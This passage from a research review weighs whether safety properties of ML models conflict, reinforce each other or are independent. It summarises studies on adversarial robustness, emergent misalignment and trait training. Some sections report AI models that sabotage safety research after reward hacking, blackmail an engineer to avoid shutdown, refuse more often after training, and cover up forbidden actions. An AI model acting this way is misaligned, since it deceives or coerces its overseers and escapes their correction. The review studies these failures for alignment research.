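The sum, called interference, stays small on a normal image because few features are active, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose a feature is absent but overlaps by 0.2 with each of 50 others. If the attacker raises each of the 50 by 0.1, the reading for the absent feature rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if it were fully present.

Superposition also makes a network harder to interpret, because each neuron responds to many unrelated features. If adversarial training reduces superposition, it should make the network both more robust and easier to interpret. Performance would probably suffer again, since a network with less superposition stores fewer features.

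Much of the evidence comes from toy networks that compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and found that more superposition made the toy networks more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

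They could test only the second direction in real networks, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of candidate features. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which suggests that features overlapped less in those versions.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack on a small synthetic classifier from the overlaps between its features. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the derived attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they made the classifier's narrow layer as wide as the number of categories, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

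### Telling the two causes apart

The two explanations differ in what they predict:

| Question | Fragile features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a feature easy to attack? | Small changes to the image destroy the pattern itself | Its direction overlaps with others that affect the decision |
| Would a network with room for every feature be robust? | No, fragile patterns would still raise its accuracy | Yes, to the extent that overlap was the problem |
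| Why does one attack fool several networks? | They learned the same fragile patterns | They arranged their features in similar ways |
| What should adversarial training remove? | Fragile features, even if there is room for them | Overlap, even between features that are not fragile |

On the second question, the evidence from real images favours a mixture of causes. Stevinson and colleagues gave image classifiers a narrow layer just before the output and compared each successful attack with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between categories. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 neurons but only 0.16 with 10. Some attacks on the wider networks still succeeded, so something other than overlap in that layer must have helped them. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. A survey,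 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that widening a layer also gives the network more capacity. Nobody has yet shown that reducing overlap in a network of fixed size makes it more robust without hurting its performance.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They estimated how many features a layer effectively stores per neuron. Adversarial training increased this number by up to 100% when networks had two categories to tell apart, and cut it by up to 60% when they had ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. This may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis saw, because their ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and may have had no spare capacity. But if networks can become more robust while storing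 more features, less superposition can't be the whole reason robust networks are easier to interpret.

The two causes can also work together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones, even in cases where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the network had less superposition. The experiment's settings made this outcome very likely, though, because the attacker could change an input by a total of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2.

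### Whether a readable gradient is a faithful one

A saliency map can look convincing and still misdescribe the network. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function of the image to the raw score of every category. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same, but the gradient of each score can show anything, including a convincing picture of a dog.

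This is a serious problem for anyone who judges explanations by how they look, but it weakens the findings above less. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, which this trick doesn't change. Ganz and colleagues did train their networks to have good-looking gradients, but the networks also became harder to attack, which a purely cosmetic change would not have achieved.

Smoother decision boundaries are another reason to trust the gradients of robust networks more. A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) show in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so the gradient at an image is a better guide to where the nearest boundary lies and which change would cross it. They also found that explanations built directly from the nearby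 boundaries are sharper even for networks that are not robust, so some of the benefit is available without adversarial training and the loss of accuracy it causes.

### A test on a language model

Text has no obvious counterpart to a recognisable picture of a dog, so a test on language models has to look at their internals instead. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on a billion tokens of text. One copy received ordinary training, and others received adversarial training, in which an attacker alters the lists of numbers that represent the words. An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy, compared with 1.64 in the ordinary one.

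Elimadi then examined how the copies complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". All of the copies were almost perfect at this. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt the robust copy's activations with 2.7% less error, and 26% fewer of its features were active at the relevant words. Both results suggest cleaner internal features, though the drop in error is small.

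A more demanding test measures how much of the network a researcher has to keep to reproduce the behaviour. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and fed the rest with activations from a sentence with the names swapped.

| Share of the behaviour recovered | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
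|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Robust training would not help a researcher content with a rough account, but it would leave one who wanted a nearly complete account with an eighth as many connections to study. The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four adversarially trained copies that passed Elimadi's checks, and again with a different collection of text. Even so, 2,000 connections are a lot to understand for one simple behaviour. Robust training also lowered the score on another task, choosing a later year to complete a date range, from 0.67 to 0.44. The attacks directly changed the numbers that represent words, which a person typing a prompt cannot do, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against reworded prompts would simplify a model in the same way.

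## The view that they reinforce each other: training one good trait in a language model improves others

The case for reinforcement in language models starts with experiments in which several good properties broke down together. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code by training the finished models further on a small, specialised set of examples. The models also began to deceive people and give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour.

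Training a model to make mistakes that aren't dangerous in themselves can still make its other answers more harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then gave each model 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and had a judge model rate the worst of ten answers to each. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, the average rose from 0.07 before fine-tuning to 0.71 after it, compared with 0.39 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

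The trivia data were merely false, so this is fairly clean evidence that damage to truthfulness can damage other properties. Vaugrante and colleagues partly reversed the effect by training the damaged models on correct answers to the same questions. Average harmfulness fell to 0.43, and in the largest model it fell from 0.80 to 0.18. But they used as many correct examples as they had used false ones, and the smaller models stayed far from their original harmfulness levels, so the effects of bad training may spread to other properties more easily than those of good training.

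*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The models were given descriptions of ways to cheat a grader and then learned to do it, which is called reward hacking. At about the same point in training, they also began trying to sabotage safety research.

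### The persona explanation

A model trained to predict a huge body of text can imitate many kinds of writer and character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a confident wrong answer is more likely to come from a careless or malicious character than a helpful one, so training on thousands of such answers moves the model towards that character and its other behaviours.

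If that is right, bad behaviour should spread less when it has an innocent explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that using training prompts that told a model to misbehave made it misbehave less once those instructions were removed. An obedient character would have written the same bad answers, so training on them did less to give the model a bad character.

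Studies of models' internals also support this view. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters, and pushing the activations along them increased misbehaviour on a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found features linked to explaining and advising that grew weaker when a model learned to give bad advice, and reactivating them could restore good behaviour. Because both studies changed the activations directly, they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This also fits the idea that training selects a character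 the model could already imitate.

Vaugrante and colleagues looked for the shift in the models' descriptions of themselves by asking each model to rate itself on six pairs of terms, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 (where 1 is the bad end) after the harmful fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the repair, and all six ratings moved together. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The match was poorest after the repair, when the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average but scored 0.43 on the harmful prompts. A single character that governed both self-ratings and behavior would not produce such a gap, so the persona account is at best incomplete.

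### Rewarding good traits

If a narrow fault can spoil a model's general character, a small amount of good training might improve it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), and of twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model turned pairs of traits and domains into difficult conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user writing about a supplement for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. The model earns credit for withdrawing the claim and for separating solid evidence from weak evidence.

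They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations. In further runs, they varied what went into the 5%.

| What went into the 5% | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| All fifteen traits in all twelve domains | Better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with 30 significant gains and 3 significant losses |
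| Health conversations only, with rewards for good behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with 14 significant gains and 1 significant loss |
| The traits in every domain except health and science | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| The conversations of the first run, with rewards for general helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

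In the first run, the average gain over the 53 evaluations was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations' topics included deception, reward hacking, scheming and medical advice, and other researchers had designed many of the evaluations for other purposes. On new conversations of the kind used in training, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and all seven traits tested improved.

The health-only run is more surprising. Its largest reported gain was on programming tasks that a model can only pass by cheating, where the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Conversations about medication don't teach a model how to behave when a software test is impossible to pass, so whatever the model learned must have been fairly general. The topics alone cannot explain the gains, since training on the same conversations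 with a different reward had no significant effect (last row of the table).

However, these results do not show that one property improves another. The main run rewarded fifteen traits at once, so if fairness improved, the obvious explanation is the reward for fairness. The health-only run covered a narrower subject but still rewarded good behaviour in general. A test of whether truthfulness improves fairness would have to reward truthfulness alone and then measure fairness. The wrong-trivia experiment is closer to that design than anything in the OpenAI study, but it mostly shows harm rather than improvement.

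The gains were also smaller on realistic inputs. Of the 53 evaluations, 16 use data from real users. The trained model did better on 14 of those 16, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out to about 11.5 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran this comparison because a model might learn to recognise tests and behave better only during them. The real-user results make that less likely to be the whole explanation for the gains, but 3.6 points is probably the better starting point for estimating the benefit in ordinary use.

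### What got worse

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the three evaluations on which the main model became significantly worse, or the one on which the model from the health-only run did. The omission is unfortunate because a reader would learn more about which properties conflict from those four results than from another dozen gains.

The one drawback they report in detail is that the model refused more often. On the alignment evaluations, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In everyday conversations they nearly doubled but stayed rare, rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The largest increase was in a test of whether users become emotionally reliant on the model, where refusals rose from 7% to 40% and the score reached a perfect 1.000.

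A model can look more honest or more harmless by saying less, as with the "No comment" answers in *TruthfulQA*. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only those cases in which both models had answered. The trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 test the very traits that the training rewarded. Without those, the average gain is about 0.06, and it is uneven:

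| Evaluation | Gain when both models answered |
|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | +0.218 |
| Avoiding forbidden answers on mental health | +0.089 |
| Medical questions | +0.078 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | +0.016 |
| Not scheming | +0.002 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |

Refusals can't explain the improvement on medical questions or impossible programming tasks. They may explain much of the improvement on scheming and on deception in written reasoning, where the advantage disappears when only the cases that both models answer are compared. That comparison is imperfect, since those cases may be the easier ones. Some of the extra refusals are surely the right response to a bad request, but they don't make the model more honest.

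The training did not make the model less capable. The trained model scored 76.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% on a set of realistic software tasks, compared with 23.4%.

### Harder to push off course

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour was robust by starting each conversation with a passage that told the model to play a bad medical adviser. Averaged over five health and mental-health evaluations, the baseline's score fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. A passage that asked for careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trained model had not simply become worse at following instructions.

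Training truthfulness and the other traits seems to have improved robustness too, but some of the training conversations included "adversarial framing", so the model may have learned part of its resistance directly. The attacks were also mild. They were fixed passages of text, and nobody searched for the wording most likely to defeat this particular model, as PGD searches for the most damaging small changes to an image.

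The other form of pressure was further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had gone through the reinforcement learning on good traits and one that had gone through no reinforcement learning.

| Average fall in score after training on bad medical advice | No reinforcement learning | With rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Two health evaluations | 0.33 | 0.26 |
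| Three evaluations of general conduct | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as they were trained to, but the training did little damage to the second model's other behaviour. This repeats the emergent misalignment experiment with a model that resists the spread. The result doesn't establish that the good traits caused the resistance, because the comparison model had skipped reinforcement learning entirely. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

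Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that characters can be more or less deeply entrenched, and that reinforcement learning may be a way to entrench good ones. This would help when an outsider tries to retrain the model for harm, but entrenched flaws would presumably also be harder for developers to fix by retraining. The researchers raise the danger of locking in the wrong character. Their model's corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, but that score comes from conversations, and they did not test whether the model had become harder for its developers to correct by training.

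### Which lessons carry over

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a related result a month earlier, and they also found that the effects of some training do not spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model acts on its own with access to tools. In the best known, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude responded with blackmail.

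Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test, or 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also reasoned openly about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore regard it as risky, since it hides the symptom that a developer would use to detect the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none.

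Another dataset worked much better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Three million tokens of this data were as effective on the blackmail-type tests as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

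Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They favour an explanation close to the persona account. They think the model treats an unfamiliar dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI systems do in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

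Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why examples alone may not be enough to teach a model the intended principle. They trained two copies of a small model on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a belief in affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese examples fitted both principles, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

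The same method also works on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then on ordinary conversations that showed good behaviour. Misbehaviour in dilemmas like those above fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on the conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. When trained on far more conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the main benefit of the documents may be that fewer conversations are needed.

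They also compared training on bare rules with training on explained ones. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful act, and one model did so in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules cut it to 2%. This suggests that a model generalises better when its training makes clear which principle the examples illustrate.

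Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide narrower evidence of the same kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), in which they used AI agents to devise training methods. The agents worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, social bias and concealing uncertainty. Methods tuned on three to five different tests of a failure also worked on another test of it that the agents had never seen, but methods tuned on a single test did not. If lowering deception on one test doesn't reliably lower it on another, we can't assume that it will improve fairness.

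Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in December 2026, although he is one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

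Lindsey's statement conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to. The first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues failed in the way he describes, and they found datasets that worked only after trying many variants. Average behaviour can also improve while a good deal of bad behaviour remains. In OpenAI's study, the rate of deceptive tool use fell from 91.3% to 67.8%, a large improvement, but the model still deceived in most of the test cases. Training on one good trait can improve others, but a developer can't assume it will without testing the model in situations very different from the training data.

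### The properties these studies leave out

The traits that improved together in these experiments were forms of conduct that a judge can recognise by reading a conversation or a record of the model's actions. Several of the properties in this report are not conduct of this kind, and the persona account gives little reason to expect them to improve as well.

None of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues name tests whether an attacker can extract training data. Chen and colleagues include "privacy violation" among their ten failures, by which they mean revealing or using personal information where the model should not. A model with a good character could well have that discretion. But a model that declines to repeat someone's address may still have an unusually low loss on the page that contains it, which is enough for an attacker to infer that the page was in the training data (membership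 inference).

**Numerical calibration.** The OpenAI training rewards a model for admitting uncertainty. When asked to say definitively what causes itchy eyes every spring, the baseline model answered that it was classic hay fever, while the trained model said that hay fever was the best fit but that it couldn't be certain. The second answer is more honest, but calibration also requires the model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. A model that says "probably" both when it is right 95% of the time and when it is right 55% of the time admits uncertainty but tells the user very little about how likely each answer is to be correct. None of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues name checks stated probabilities.

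**Group fairness.** A model has the fairness trait if its standards would still look fair if the people involved swapped identities. A judge can assess that from a single conversation, but a gap in error rates between two groups appears only over many decisions. When the groups' base rates differ, the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues applies however fair-minded the model is.

**Interpretability of internals.** Jagadeesh and colleagues found that a second model could still detect misbehaviour from the trained model's written reasoning, but they did not examine whether the training made the model's internals easier or harder to understand. The work on persona features shows that researchers can find traces of a bad character inside a model, but they have not yet compared how easy these traces are to find in models with and without training on good traits.

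## The view that most properties are independent and side effects come from the method

If the properties competed, we would expect their scores to be negatively correlated across a large collection of models, and if they shared a cause, positively correlated. Researchers scored hundreds of image classifiers on many properties. Conflicts were rare, and even some properties that sound closely related were only weakly correlated.

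### 326 classifiers on nine dimensions

Hesse and colleagues scored their 326 ImageNet classifiers on accuracy, calibration error, class balance and number of weights. They measured robustness to attacks, to corruptions such as blur, and to out-of-domain images such as sketches. They also measured object focus, which is high if a new background rarely changes the answer, and shape bias, the tendency to go by an object's outline rather than its texture. For each pair of dimensions they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the classifiers in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

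Despite the shared name, adversarial robustness and corruption robustness had a correlation of only 0.01, so knowing how well a classifier withstands an attacker doesn't help predict how well it handles a blurred photograph. But corruption robustness and out-of-domain robustness had a correlation of 0.80.

One of the few signs of conflict was a correlation of 0.49 between class balance and calibration error, meaning classifiers that treat categories more evenly tend to be worse calibrated. Part of this correlation may come from how Hesse and colleagues measure class balance. Their score is √((1 − a)(1 − c)), where a is the standard deviation of accuracy across categories and c is the standard deviation of average confidence. If both are 0.2, the score is 0.80. Dividing all the classifier's confidences by eight would leave its answers unchanged and ruin its calibration, but c would fall to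 0.025 and the score would rise to 0.88. A classifier with low confidence in every answer would therefore look both fair and badly calibrated.

The correlation of 0.01 also averages over opposite tendencies. Among convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, the more adversarially robust ones were less robust to corruptions. Among transformers, which let each part of an image draw on every other part, the more adversarially robust ones were also more robust to corruptions. The negative relation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, not in those trained on a larger version. When Hesse and colleagues selected models like those in an earlier study, they got a correlation of 0.65. It is therefore too strong to call these two properties independent. But because the relation changes sign with the architecture and the training data,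 it can hardly follow from the two properties alone, which agrees with the third view.

Most of the dimensions other than calibration and number of weights improved together, which fits the reinforcement view better. Object focus was correlated with everything except calibration error, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that classifiers that attend to the object may have learned something less superficial. Other attempts to find a single trait that explains good performance have had disappointing results. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares 48 models on their preference for shape over texture and for coarse or fine detail, and concludes that these preferences don't accurately predict how well a model will perform overall.

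### The same property under different training

Hesse and colleagues looked for side effects by comparing matched groups of networks that differ mainly in training or design. The table gives group averages, with robustness measured relative to ordinary accuracy.

| Change | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Out-of-domain robustness | Calibration error | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
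| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then training of the last layer only | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
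| Long training with a modern recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| B-cos design, meant to aid interpretability | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.58 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.0033 → 0.0115 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, including the rise in calibration error in the third row. But a larger training set improved most things at once, and so did self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabeled images before being trained on the task. The effect of pre-training on adversarial robustness depended on how developers then trained the network. Robustness was 1.5 times that of ordinary networks when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only half that of ordinary networks when they trained the last layer and froze the rest. The networks in the two comparisons are not all the same, but it would be hard to explain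 this reversal by a conflict between the properties.

The B-cos networks complicate the case that safety properties reinforce each other. Their design pushes the weights to line up with the input, which makes the networks' decisions easier to explain. Adversarially trained classifiers had turned out to be more interpretable, but the B-cos networks, which were designed for interpretability, were less robust in all three senses, and their calibration error more than tripled. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the design limits what the network can express.

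Most of the adversarial robustness that the long training recipe appears to add depends on the choice of attack. Adversarial robustness nearly quadrupled under the fast gradient sign method and PGD, the attacks Hesse and colleagues normally used, while corruption robustness fell sharply. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks, the same networks improved only from 0.03 to 0.05. Anyone who tested this recipe with the weaker attacks alone would have reported a large trade-off between the two kinds of robustness that mostly isn't there. The statistically significant correlations, however, held up under AutoAttack.

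### Over 500 classifiers, with the method's effect removed

A more direct test of the third view would remove the effects of the training methods on the scores and check whether the properties are still related. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues did roughly this with 521 models in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Each model identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classified land use from satellite images, or detected breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Each task included realistic changes in the data, such as new cameras, later years or a different hospital.

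Corso and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, robustness to these changes, adversarial robustness, calibration, and the ability to recognise inputs unrelated to the task. They sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores. If ensembles, for example, do well on both robustness and calibration, this step stops that from creating a correlation between the two in the pooled data.

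Little correlation remained. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Corso and colleagues describe this as almost no intrinsic correlation. That slightly overstates the result, because an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is close to the correlation between class balance and calibration error that looked like a conflict above.

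Two relations were more general. Accuracy and adversarial robustness were weakly negatively correlated. Calibration and robustness to changed data were positively correlated on all three tasks, mostly because of the fine-tuned models. I expect the scoring alone to produce some of this positive correlation, because the calibration score includes calibration on the changed data. A model that loses accuracy there without losing confidence therefore gets lower scores for both robustness and calibration.

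Corso and colleagues favour underspecification as the explanation. A modern network has so many weights that a huge number of settings fit the training data equally well, and these settings can differ in every respect that the training didn't reward. This would make the properties independent, but it is not reassuring for developers, because a property that nobody measures could take almost any value.

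Independence also doesn't stop a single method from improving several properties. Combining the outputs of up to five models improved every measure except the recognition of irrelevant inputs, even though Corso and colleagues had picked the combinations for accuracy alone. This raised the average of the five scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.12. Fine-tuning large pre-trained models raised it by about 0.08, as did the better of two ways of varying the training images. Temperature scaling, by contrast, usually improved calibration and left the other properties unchanged. If the properties are separate, one would hope for results like this, because developers could then fix them one at a time and combine the fixes.

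This view is hard to test for adversarial robustness. Only adversarial training has raised it substantially and consistently, and adversarial training makes other properties worse. When only one method works for a property, researchers can't tell from experiments whether the harm comes from the property or from the method.

A weak correlation also doesn't rule out a trade-off between two properties in the best achievable models. Corso and colleagues chose many training settings at random, so many of their models were worse than they needed to be. Such models can vary freely on both properties even if the best ones can't. The researchers acknowledge that better or worse models than theirs might show different relations.

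### Designing a method without the side effect

If side effects come from the method, it should be possible to design a method that avoids them. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) tried to do this in *PixMix* with data augmentation, the common practice of altering training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. They had noticed that existing kinds of augmentation tended to improve some safety measures and worsen others.

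PixMix mixes training photographs with pictures that have a complex structure but belong to no category. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images computed to excite a particular neuron as much as possible. The procedure for each photograph is simple:

1. Half of the time, apply a standard alteration such as a rotation.
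2. Choose a random number of mixing rounds, from none to four.
3. In each round, take either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or one of the collected pictures, and blend it in by adding or multiplying the pixel values.
4. Train the network to give the result the photograph's original label.

The table compares this with ordinary training and with Mixup, an older method that blends pairs of training images and their labels. The networks had to sort small photographs into 100 categories.

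| Measure | Ordinary training | Mixup | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0% | 48.0% | 30.5% |
| Error under attack | 96.8% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Calibration error | 31.2% | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Detection of irrelevant images (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 77.7 | 71.7 | 89.3 |

Mixup improved calibration but made the network worse at noticing irrelevant images. PixMix improved both, so that conflict came from Mixup. PixMix's results also depended on which pictures it used. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced their pictures with an existing set of black-and-white fractals, calibration error was still only 12.0%, but error under attack rose to 98.2%, which is worse than with ordinary training.

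However, PixMix raised accuracy under attack only slightly, from 3.2% to 7.1%, and on ImageNet that accuracy fell to zero for every method tested, including PixMix. PixMix is good evidence that developers can improve calibration and several kinds of everyday robustness together, but not that they can add strong adversarial robustness without making other properties worse.

### Tracing side effects to memorisation

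Attributing a side effect to the method explains little unless we can say what about the method caused it. Duddu and colleagues try to do this with their conjecture about overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, and a model can memorise a few unusual records without overfitting.

They list factors that influence one or both:

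- the size of the training set, and how many rare categories it contains;
- the number of attributes in each record;
- how far the model relies on patterns that stay the same when the data change;
- how smoothly the loss varies;
- how different the model's outputs are for different groups of people, for training data and other data, or for different models;
- how close the training records lie to the decision boundary;
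- the size of the model.

A defence against one risk can affect other risks by changing some of these factors. If it raises a factor that increases another risk, or lowers a factor that reduces that risk, the framework predicts that the defence makes the risk worse. If it lowers a factor that increases the risk, or raises one that reduces it, the framework predicts that the defence reduces the risk. When several factors lead to conflicting predictions, an expert has to judge which factor dominates.

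Duddu and colleagues surveyed seven defences and eight risks, which makes 56 combinations, and listed 14 that nobody had studied. One of these was the effect of group fairness on data reconstruction, an attack that tries to recover a person's record from the model's output. Their prediction goes as follows:

1. Group fairness and data reconstruction have a factor in common, namely how much the model's outputs differ between groups.
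2. Training for group fairness makes the outputs for different groups more alike.
3. Reconstruction is easier when the outputs differ more, because they then reveal more about the person.
4. Fairness training should therefore make reconstruction harder.
5. Reconstruction is already harder when records have many attributes, so the benefit should show up only when there are few.

They tested this on census records, with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To make it fair, they trained it against a second network that predicted each person's race and sex from the income prediction. This training raised the rate at which the less favoured sex received the high-income prediction from 30% of the other sex's rate to 91%. For race, the figure rose from 47% to 94%. The attacker was a third network, trained on 7,735 other records to infer a person's attributes from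 the income prediction.

With ten attributes per record, the attacker's average reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 after fairness training, as predicted. At 20 attributes the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training, and at 30 it was 0.95 without it and 0.94 with it. These results also match the prediction, but they are weaker evidence for it, because the attacker's error against the ordinary network was already about as high as it ever got, so fairness training had little room to increase it.

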